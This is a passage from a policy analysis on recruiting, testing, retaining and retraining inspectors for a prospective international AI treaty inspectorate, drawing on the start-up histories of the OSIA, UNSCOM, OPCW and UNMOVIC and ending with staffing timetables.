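Field performance is the hardest to measure because nobody knows what inspectors have missed. The IAEA keeps records of how closely its field measurements match declarations at each facility, but a close match could mean either that both figures are right or that a cheat stayed within the tolerance. An AI inspectorate could get better evidence by secretly testing its inspectors. With the operator's consent, exercise staff could replace one working board with a fake at a real data centre before a routine visit. They would have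 to tell the inspectors soon afterwards, before a false accusation reached a government.

### How many violations must a trainee find?

By the formula given earlier for mock inspections, a team must find all 29 of 29 planted violations to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of them. A team whose true rate is exactly 90% would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time.

A perfect score is a harsh requirement for a good team. One that really finds 95% of violations has only a 23% chance of getting all 29. The inspectorate can allow a few misses if it plants more violations:

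| Misses allowed | Violations needed | Chance that a 95% team passes | Chance that a 98% team passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

Few programmes could do this for each person. The five-day exercise contained three violations, so someone would need ten weeks at the mock site to encounter 29. One site working fifty weeks a year would take ten years to test fifty people individually.

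An easier way is to pool the results of many teams. If ten teams each found all three violations in their exercise, the total of 30 out of 30 would meet the standard, and the site could collect those results in two and a half years at four classes a year. But the result would describe the training programme, not any particular inspector. A group of 29 people who each find 95% of violations and one who finds 20% still averages more than 92%. Violations in the same exercise are also not fully separate tests, since a team that trusts a false floor plan may miss all three. More exercises with fewer violations in each would be safer.

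Individual tests can use small simulated cases. A trainee might receive a job log, a chip inventory and a day of power data, and have 20 minutes to decide whether the three records agree. At that pace, even the version with 46 violations and an equal number of honest cases would take about 31 hours. But simulated cases test only desk work, and someone who does well on them may still overlook a locked door during an inspection.

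The test needs honest cases, just as mock inspections need innocent hosts, because false alarms could easily outnumber real discoveries in the field. If 10 of every 1,000 records are false, an inspector who detects 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 wrong ones.

For each person, the inspectorate could settle for a test that excludes weak trainees without proving that the others reach 90%. For example, a trainee could judge 12 altered records and 12 honest ones in one day, and pass by finding at least 10 of the altered ones with no more than two false alarms. Someone who detects 95% of violations would meet the first condition 98% of the time, while someone who detects 60% would meet it only 8% of the time. But someone who detects 80% would still meet it 56% of the time, so the final board should consider this result alongside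 the mentor's notes and the team exercise, and a borderline trainee should take a second set of cases.

### When experienced inspectors leave

An inspectorate gains little from qualifying an inspector who soon leaves. The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" and normally limits professional staff to seven years, though language staff are exempt, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). A limit like this opens posts to more nationalities and brings in people with recent experience elsewhere.

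It also removes people just as they become most useful. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their term in 2023. The pandemic had limited junior inspectors' chances to gain experience, so those next in line were less prepared than usual.

The OPCW's member states have gradually added exceptions:

- Former inspectors may return for up to three years if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available. They can fill at most 20% of inspector posts. Some version of this rule has existed since 2014.
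- OPCW (2023) allowed the director general to extend contracts by a year at a time, up to three extra years, for no more than ten people at once.
- OPCW (2025) allowed former staff to compete for certain posts and serve another seven years, normally after three years away. At most 20 such people may serve at a time, and nobody can return this way twice.

Some states had blocked the rehiring of former inspectors in 2023 because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. The objection was reasonable, since former staff come disproportionately from countries that have already had posts, and the cap of 20 only partly answers it. The OPCW reports that rehired inspectors have had a "noticeable positive impact", but it gives no figures, and its secretariat is not neutral because it has long described the tenure limit as a problem.

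Training would take up a substantial part of an AI inspector's seven-year term. The introductory and measurement courses described earlier take 16 weeks, and adding a year of supervised fieldwork leaves about 5.7 years for independent work. A ten-year term would leave about 8.7 years, roughly 50% more, with the same initial training.

But AI knowledge ages quickly, and someone who left a chip maker ten years ago may know less about current hardware than a new recruit. A sensible compromise would be seven years for technical specialists and ten for team leaders and interviewers, whose skills last longer. The inspectorate should also vary the length of its first contracts so that the people it hires in its first year don't all leave at once.

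Even without a fixed term, an inspectorate can lose many people at once. The IAEA feared this in the 2000s, when its staff had to retire at 62. According to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) thought the shortage could be particularly severe in uranium enrichment, a speciality that matters greatly for finding secret programmes. An AI inspectorate should count departures by skill as well as in total, because losing seven of fifty people is manageable unless they include the only two who can detect forged checkpoints.

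Recorded interviews can preserve some of departing inspectors' knowledge. The interviewer should go through one inspection at a time, asking what first seemed wrong, which innocent explanations the inspector considered, and what ruled them out, because general questions about a career tend to produce anecdotes. The interviewer should also have the inspection report at hand, because people remember their successes as more deliberate than they were. The recordings would contain hosts' secrets, so the inspectorate would need one version for its files and another, with the country and site disguised, for teaching.

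Organisations can also spread knowledge by lending staff to each other. Pepper, Gallucci and colleagues (2017), in *Feasibility Study of a Interlaboratory Exchange Program for Safeguards Professional Development*, interviewed managers at American nuclear laboratories and surveyed likely candidates for exchanges, 29 of whom replied. Everyone liked the idea. Managers mostly wanted stays of three to six months, long enough for a visitor to become useful, but many of the candidates had young children and worried about long absences. Money was probably the biggest obstacle. Visitors would also have to repeat training from their home laboratory, and some managers feared that the host would hire their staff. The study found that two laboratories did not need to swap people at the same time, which makes exchanges easier to arrange.

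An AI inspectorate could send each specialist to a public computing centre for three months midway through their term, where they would install new chips, repair failed ones and see how errors arise in real logs. An AI developer could offer more advanced experience, but a public centre is the safer choice because the specialist might later have to inspect that developer.

### How often to retrain

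Inspectors have long needed more than their initial training. By the 1980s the IAEA was running separate courses for new and experienced inspectors, some of them at an operating nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. Some qualifications at the OPCW lapse, and in the year to July 2025 two of its analytical chemists had to recertify to remain operational.

Nuclear technology changes slowly enough to allow long deadlines for retraining. The NRC gives some inspectors who move to a different reactor up to two years to complete the training for its design. In AI, a new generation of chips could arrive in that time, and according to the estimate quoted earlier, capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

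A reasonable starting point for AI inspectors is a one-week refresher every year. If changes come at random times, inspectors who retrain every T months learn about each change T/2 months late on average. For an inspectorate of fifty, the choice looks like this:

| Interval | Average delay | Inspector-weeks away from other work each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 months | 25 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 50 |
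| 6 months | 3 months | 100 |

At 44 working weeks a year, the yearly course takes up slightly more than one full-time inspector's working time, and a six-monthly one takes up more than two inspectors' time. That is a lot of staff time to gain three months, especially when many of the changes will not matter to every inspector. The inspectorate could cover urgent changes with a half-day lesson before anyone visits a site that uses a new chip or training method. Someone at headquarters has to learn about a change before it can be taught, so part of the computation team's job should be to follow new research.

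The yearly training week should focus on tasks that inspectors rarely perform. An inspector who has counted chips at twenty sites since the last course doesn't need to practice that, but may not have handled a refused request or a forged checkpoint for two years. The NRC similarly aims refresher training at important tasks that are difficult and seldom performed. The inspectorate could log what each inspector has done and choose exercises that cover what they haven't done recently.

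No one has tested whether a year is the right interval between refresher courses for AI inspectors. The inspectorate could test this by giving inspectors simulated cases when they arrive, before any lessons. If they do as well on familiar equipment as they did a year earlier, the inspectorate can teach that part of the course every second year, and inspectors can spend the time on inspections.

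## Training a first group before or soon after a treaty

A new inspectorate has no experienced inspectors to teach recruits or take them into the field. Four arms control bodies have started this way since 1988. One had almost three years to prepare and another had less than two months, but all four relied heavily on people who already knew the weapons.

### How four inspectorates started

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on 8 December 1987, the United States had no agency to carry out the inspections and little practice in inspecting. *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter of an official history, records that the United States carried out one inspection in 1987 under a European agreement on military exercises. The new On-Site Inspection Agency received its first 40 staff on 8 February 1988 and inspected its first Soviet site on 1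 July, less than five months later.

Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, reports that some of the agency's first staff had served in units that operated the American missiles the treaty banned, and others had been military attachés in the Soviet Union. The first team leaders spoke Russian and had commanded small units. They tested and interviewed the linguists and technicians who would join their teams, so the agency recruited people who already had language skills instead of teaching languages itself. Before the treaty took effect in June, the staff held mock inspections in the United States and Europe to work out their procedures.

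The agency published Willford's history itself, and the history mentions no botched inspections, so it is better evidence of how quickly the agency started than of how well it inspected. The history does show that the first group was soon too small. A later treaty on conventional forces in Europe had six official languages and required many more inspections, and the agency grew from 241 people at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later. The agency held about 100 mock inspections in the year before that treaty took effect.

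UNSCOM, the UN commission set up after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, had a team in Iraq within two months of its creation. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's chief inspectors received three days of training in Bahrain and everyone else learned on the job. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, describes the first months as improvised. Until August 1991, the teams flew to Iraq in a barely airworthy plane leased from Romania's national airline.

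Governments lent UNSCOM its inspectors, sometimes for only two weeks. UNSCOM often couldn't get the same people back, so new arrivals spent much of their time learning about the sites and the Iraqi staff. Governments sent some of their best experts at first and less experienced ones later. Borrowing inspectors also made it easier for Iraq to claim that a few countries controlled the commission.

Even so, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of many chemical weapons, and its experts noticed things a newly trained generalist would have missed. Iraq said a factory in the desert made a bacterial pesticide. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, explains that the factory's drying machine could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size for people to breathe deep into their lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had meant the factory to produce biological weapons.

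The OPCW had far more warning. States opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993 and set up a commission to prepare for it. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, so nobody knew the date until that happened on 31 October 1996. According to the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Final Report* (1997), 148 trainees began in January 1997 and used three-quarters of the roughly 15,000 items of equipment the commission had bought. By mid-April, 97 of the commission's 162 member states still owed money toward the budget for those 180 days, and together they owed more than a third of it.

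The convention took effect on 29 April, a month before the course ended. OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997) reports that 25 of the 146 remaining trainees came from countries that had not ratified it. The OPCW appointed 114 of the other 121 and kept seven on probation. Some of the 25 evidently joined later, since the staff in January 1998 included Russians and Iranians, whose countries ratified after the course. For its second class, the OPCW accepted only citizens of countries that had ratified before training began.

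That class took almost eight months to recruit. The OPCW wanted at least 90 trainees but, according to OPCW (1998), chose 79 from as many as 1,500 applicants. By then its first inspectors had completed 134 inspections, some of which led to disputes over what the convention meant. *Opening Ceremony for the Inauguration of OPCW Training Group B* (Voorhoeve and Bustani, 1998) records that the OPCW therefore decided to teach inspectors the political side of their work as well as the technical side.

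UNMOVIC had the most time to train, because Iraq refused to admit its inspectors. The Security Council created it in December 1999. Its first month-long course trained 44 inspectors from 19 countries in the summer of 2000 (Devenport, *Arms Inspectors Ready for Business*, 2000). In December UNMOVIC expected to have 72 trained people, which UN officials thought was a third to a half of what it needed (Al Bawaba, *UN*, 2000). By June 2001 it had about 180 (McMahon, 2001).

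*Fifth General Training Course for future UNMOVIC Inspectors* (Blix, 2002) describes lectures on Iraq's weapons, earlier inspections, inspectors' rights, and the country's history, culture and religions. The Arms Control Association notes that UNSCOM had been accused of cultural insensitivity. UNMOVIC bought its own equipment, so trainees could practise on the instruments they would use in Iraq.

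UNMOVIC's inspections began in November 2002 and ended the following March, shortly before the American-led invasion. Despite the training, field teams and report writers in New York competed for the same few experienced people, and UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters who knew Iraqi technical jargon.

### Does AI have the experts that made fast starts possible?

| Inspectorate | Time to prepare | Initial training | What recruits already knew |
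|---|---|---|---|
| On-Site Inspection Agency | Less than five months from first staff to first inspection | Mock inspections | Missiles, the Soviet military, Russian |
| UNSCOM | Less than two months | Three days, for chief inspectors only | Weapons development and production |
| OPCW | Six months' notice, after almost four years of planning | About five months | Chemical plants or munitions |
| UNMOVIC | Almost three years | About a month | Biology, chemistry or missiles |

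In all four cases, the courses mainly taught experts how to inspect. The OPCW required its chemical industry specialists to have at least six years of hands-on work in plants, and time in sales or management did not count. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told one class, "We want to add something important to your professional equipment" (Blix, 2002, *The UNMOVIC Mission*).

The four cases can't show how much the training itself achieved. UNSCOM provided almost no training but could borrow some of the world's best experts. UNMOVIC trained everyone, but it also inherited UNSCOM's files and about a third of its experienced staff. UNMOVIC judged its own methods favourably, but it had an interest in doing so. It also warns that many of its lessons may not apply elsewhere, because the Security Council imposed the inspections on a defeated country.

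An AI inspectorate would have plenty of candidates for counting chips. Data-centre technicians handle the hardware every day, and retired nuclear and chemical inspectors know how to handle seals, work with hosts and write reports.

People who have managed very large training runs are much scarcer, and they work for a few companies in a few countries. UNMOVIC had the same difficulty finding people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk. Some AI engineers might be willing to help. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to pace automated AI development, though signing a letter takes much less commitment than leaving a highly paid job.

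AI also has no equivalent of the military attachés. The On-Site Inspection Agency could recruit officers who had already worked observing the Soviet military, but few American or Chinese engineers have worked in the other country's large data centres. A first AI group could therefore be ready to check inventories long before it could judge a rival's training records.

### Proposals for preparing now

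Governments could begin to close these gaps without a treaty, and several groups have suggested how. Panda and James McKeon want the nuclear and AI communities to talk more, and propose an exchange of experts on verification. They urge people to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They also warn that AI researchers often confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes with the verification of arms control agreements between states. An exchange could cover both by pairing AI engineers with former IAEA inspectors and with people who have inspected missile bases.

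A smaller programme already teaches nuclear specialists about AI. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first group of this accelerator, which gives mid-career national security staff practical knowledge of AI. The programme covers AI in nuclear policy, not treaty inspection, but a similar week could help an experienced arms control inspector decide whether to retrain.

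IFP makes 23 recommendations to American policymakers, including that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, as well as hardware testbeds open to government, companies and nonprofits. IFP also recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical capacity.

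The 23 recommendations don't include a course for inspectors, but trainees could practise on the testbeds, and the engineers who built them could teach. If the consortium reserved a few weeks a year for classes from the start, it would not have to fit them around the researchers' experiments later.

The Safe AI Forum brought together American, Chinese and other authors, who treat joint research as a problem of trust. Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could develop verification methods that each would accept, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The approach governments favour would affect whether a first class needs more interviewers or more hardware engineers. Joint research would also produce people in both countries who had tested the same equipment and could become the first instructors.

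Governments also have to keep trained specialists available. The Acronym Institute argued for a permanent UN inspection body because hastily assembled inspectors have uneven training and no experience of working together. When the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, it had a roster of 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The commission's final report urged the UN to preserve their expertise.

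### Could early training teach the wrong methods?

Inspectors trained before a treaty exists might learn the wrong methods. If a course teaches them to open servers and the treaty then allows only remote monitoring, they will have wasted much of their training time. They might also keep habits that the treaty forbids, or encourage negotiators to choose methods the inspectors already know.

The four histories support this objection, because each organization knew what rights its inspectors would have before it trained them. The On-Site Inspection Agency began after the missile treaty was signed, the OPCW trained its inspectors four years after states had agreed on the convention's text, and both UN commissions worked under Security Council resolutions.

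There is some precedent for starting earlier. In May 1990, President George H. W. Bush told the On-Site Inspection Agency to prepare for several agreements, some of which were still under negotiation. One was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect seven years later. Preparing early let the United States inspect as soon as the other treaties came into force, but it also meant planning for work that might be years away.

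Most of an inspector's training doesn't depend on the treaty's exact terms. In the 14-week syllabus proposed earlier, the first week covers the treaty and the last three cover the exam and the practice inspection. An inspectorate could teach the other ten weeks now, with small changes later, and add these four once governments agree on the text. The measurement course is riskier to teach early, because the treaty might not allow all the instruments.

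A small first class also limits the potential loss. Eighteen people taking 16 weeks of courses give up about five and a half person-years. If no treaty follows, they can use much of what they learned as auditors or national regulators.

### A timetable for 100 inspectors

Suppose an inspectorate wants 100 qualified inspectors, a figure chosen only for illustration. It teaches classes of 18, and 80% of each class eventually qualifies:

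18 × 0.8 = 14.4 inspectors per class

100 / 14.4 ≈ 6.9, so it needs seven classes.

If inspectors serve for seven years, about 14 leave each year, and one class a year replaces them.

The number of classes depends heavily on how many trainees qualify. The OPCW appointed 94% of the eligible people in its first group at once, and at that rate six classes would be enough. But if four stages of the pipeline each lost a fifth of its trainees, as in the illustration near the start, only about seven people from each class would qualify, and the inspectorate would need 14 classes.

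The time required depends on a few more assumptions:

- Recruiting the first class takes eight months, as it did for the OPCW's second class.
- The introductory and measurement courses together take 16 weeks.
- A team of six instructors can teach two classes a year and update the lessons in between.
- The mock data centre has room for four classes a year.
- After the courses, trainees spend a year in supervised fieldwork, with two trainees to each supervisor.
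- The inspectorate can borrow nine supervisors at the start, such as former nuclear inspectors and data-centre engineers. Its own inspectors can supervise others as soon as they qualify.

| Year | Classes taught | Trainees in fieldwork | Supervisors available | Qualified by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 36 | 23 | 43 |
| 4 | 0 | 72 | 52 | 101 |

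Clearances need not delay this timetable. If the inspectorate chooses recruits 19 weeks before the course starts, a clearance that takes 35 weeks will be finished just as the courses end. That leaves about 16 weeks to advertise and interview before choosing recruits.

A shortage of instructors could easily delay the whole programme. With one team teaching two classes a year, the inspectorate would take five years to reach 100 inspectors, however many supervisors it had. In this timetable it needs a second team only in the third year, so it should borrow that team's six members from laboratories or companies. By then, some of the first class could also help teach.

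Once the inspectorate has enough instructors, the supply of experienced supervisors limits how fast it can train people. A rich inspectorate could hire four teams of instructors, build a second mock data centre and finish training in less than three years. But all 126 trainees would then reach the field before anyone had qualified, and they would need 63 supervisors, none of whom would have inspected an AI data centre. The slower timetable lets each group learn from the one before it.

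If recruitment began in January 2027, the inspectorate would have 14 inspectors at the end of 2028 and about 100 at the end of 2030. Starting recruitment at the end of 2027, Guterres's deadline for a global framework, would delay both dates by a year.

Governments could save time by putting one class through both the courses and the fieldwork before a treaty. The inspectorate would then have 14 inspectors on the day the treaty took effect and could reach 100 in three years instead of four. Without a treaty, that class would have to do its fieldwork at domestic data centres whose operators agreed to take part, so it would get little practice with a hostile host.

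### A compressed version

Governments might not be willing to wait even two years for the first inspectors. The following untested plan would send out a first group six months after a treaty is signed.

| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | Governments and companies lend 36 experienced people |
| 9–16 | Two classes learn the treaty, AI chips, inventory and sampling, seals, interviewing and report writing |
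| 17–22 | Both classes do mock inspections, then trial visits to real data centres |
| 23–26 | The inspectorate chooses about 29 people and plans the first inspections |

An eight-week course for experienced people is not unusually short. UNMOVIC's first course lasted a month, and the OPCW trained a new group in seven weeks in 2004, according to its *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004). By then, though, the OPCW had experienced inspectors for the newcomers to accompany.

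The most important thing the compressed plan gives up is the supervised year. A former nuclear or chemical inspector should therefore lead each team, even if a data-centre engineer knows far more about the equipment. Tucker thinks the best chief inspectors in Iraq combined a diplomat's discretion with a scientist's objectivity and a trial lawyer's scepticism. Eight weeks of lessons will not produce that combination, so the inspectorate would have to choose people who already have it.

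The plan also halves the teaching time. Inspectors would not learn to rerun part of a training run, find forged checkpoints or assess a whole country for hidden sites. The host would know this and could cheat in those areas. Inspectors should therefore start by checking declared chips and installing seals and cameras, and check claims about training runs later. The American missile inspectors also began by checking the other side's inventory.

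Borrowed staff would recreate the problems UNSCOM had. Most would come from the few countries with large data centres, and some would return to their old employers within months. The inspectorate would have little time to vet them, so it should keep them away from code and model weights. It should offer the best of them its own contracts within a year, and give them the missing eight weeks of training before asking them to judge a training run.
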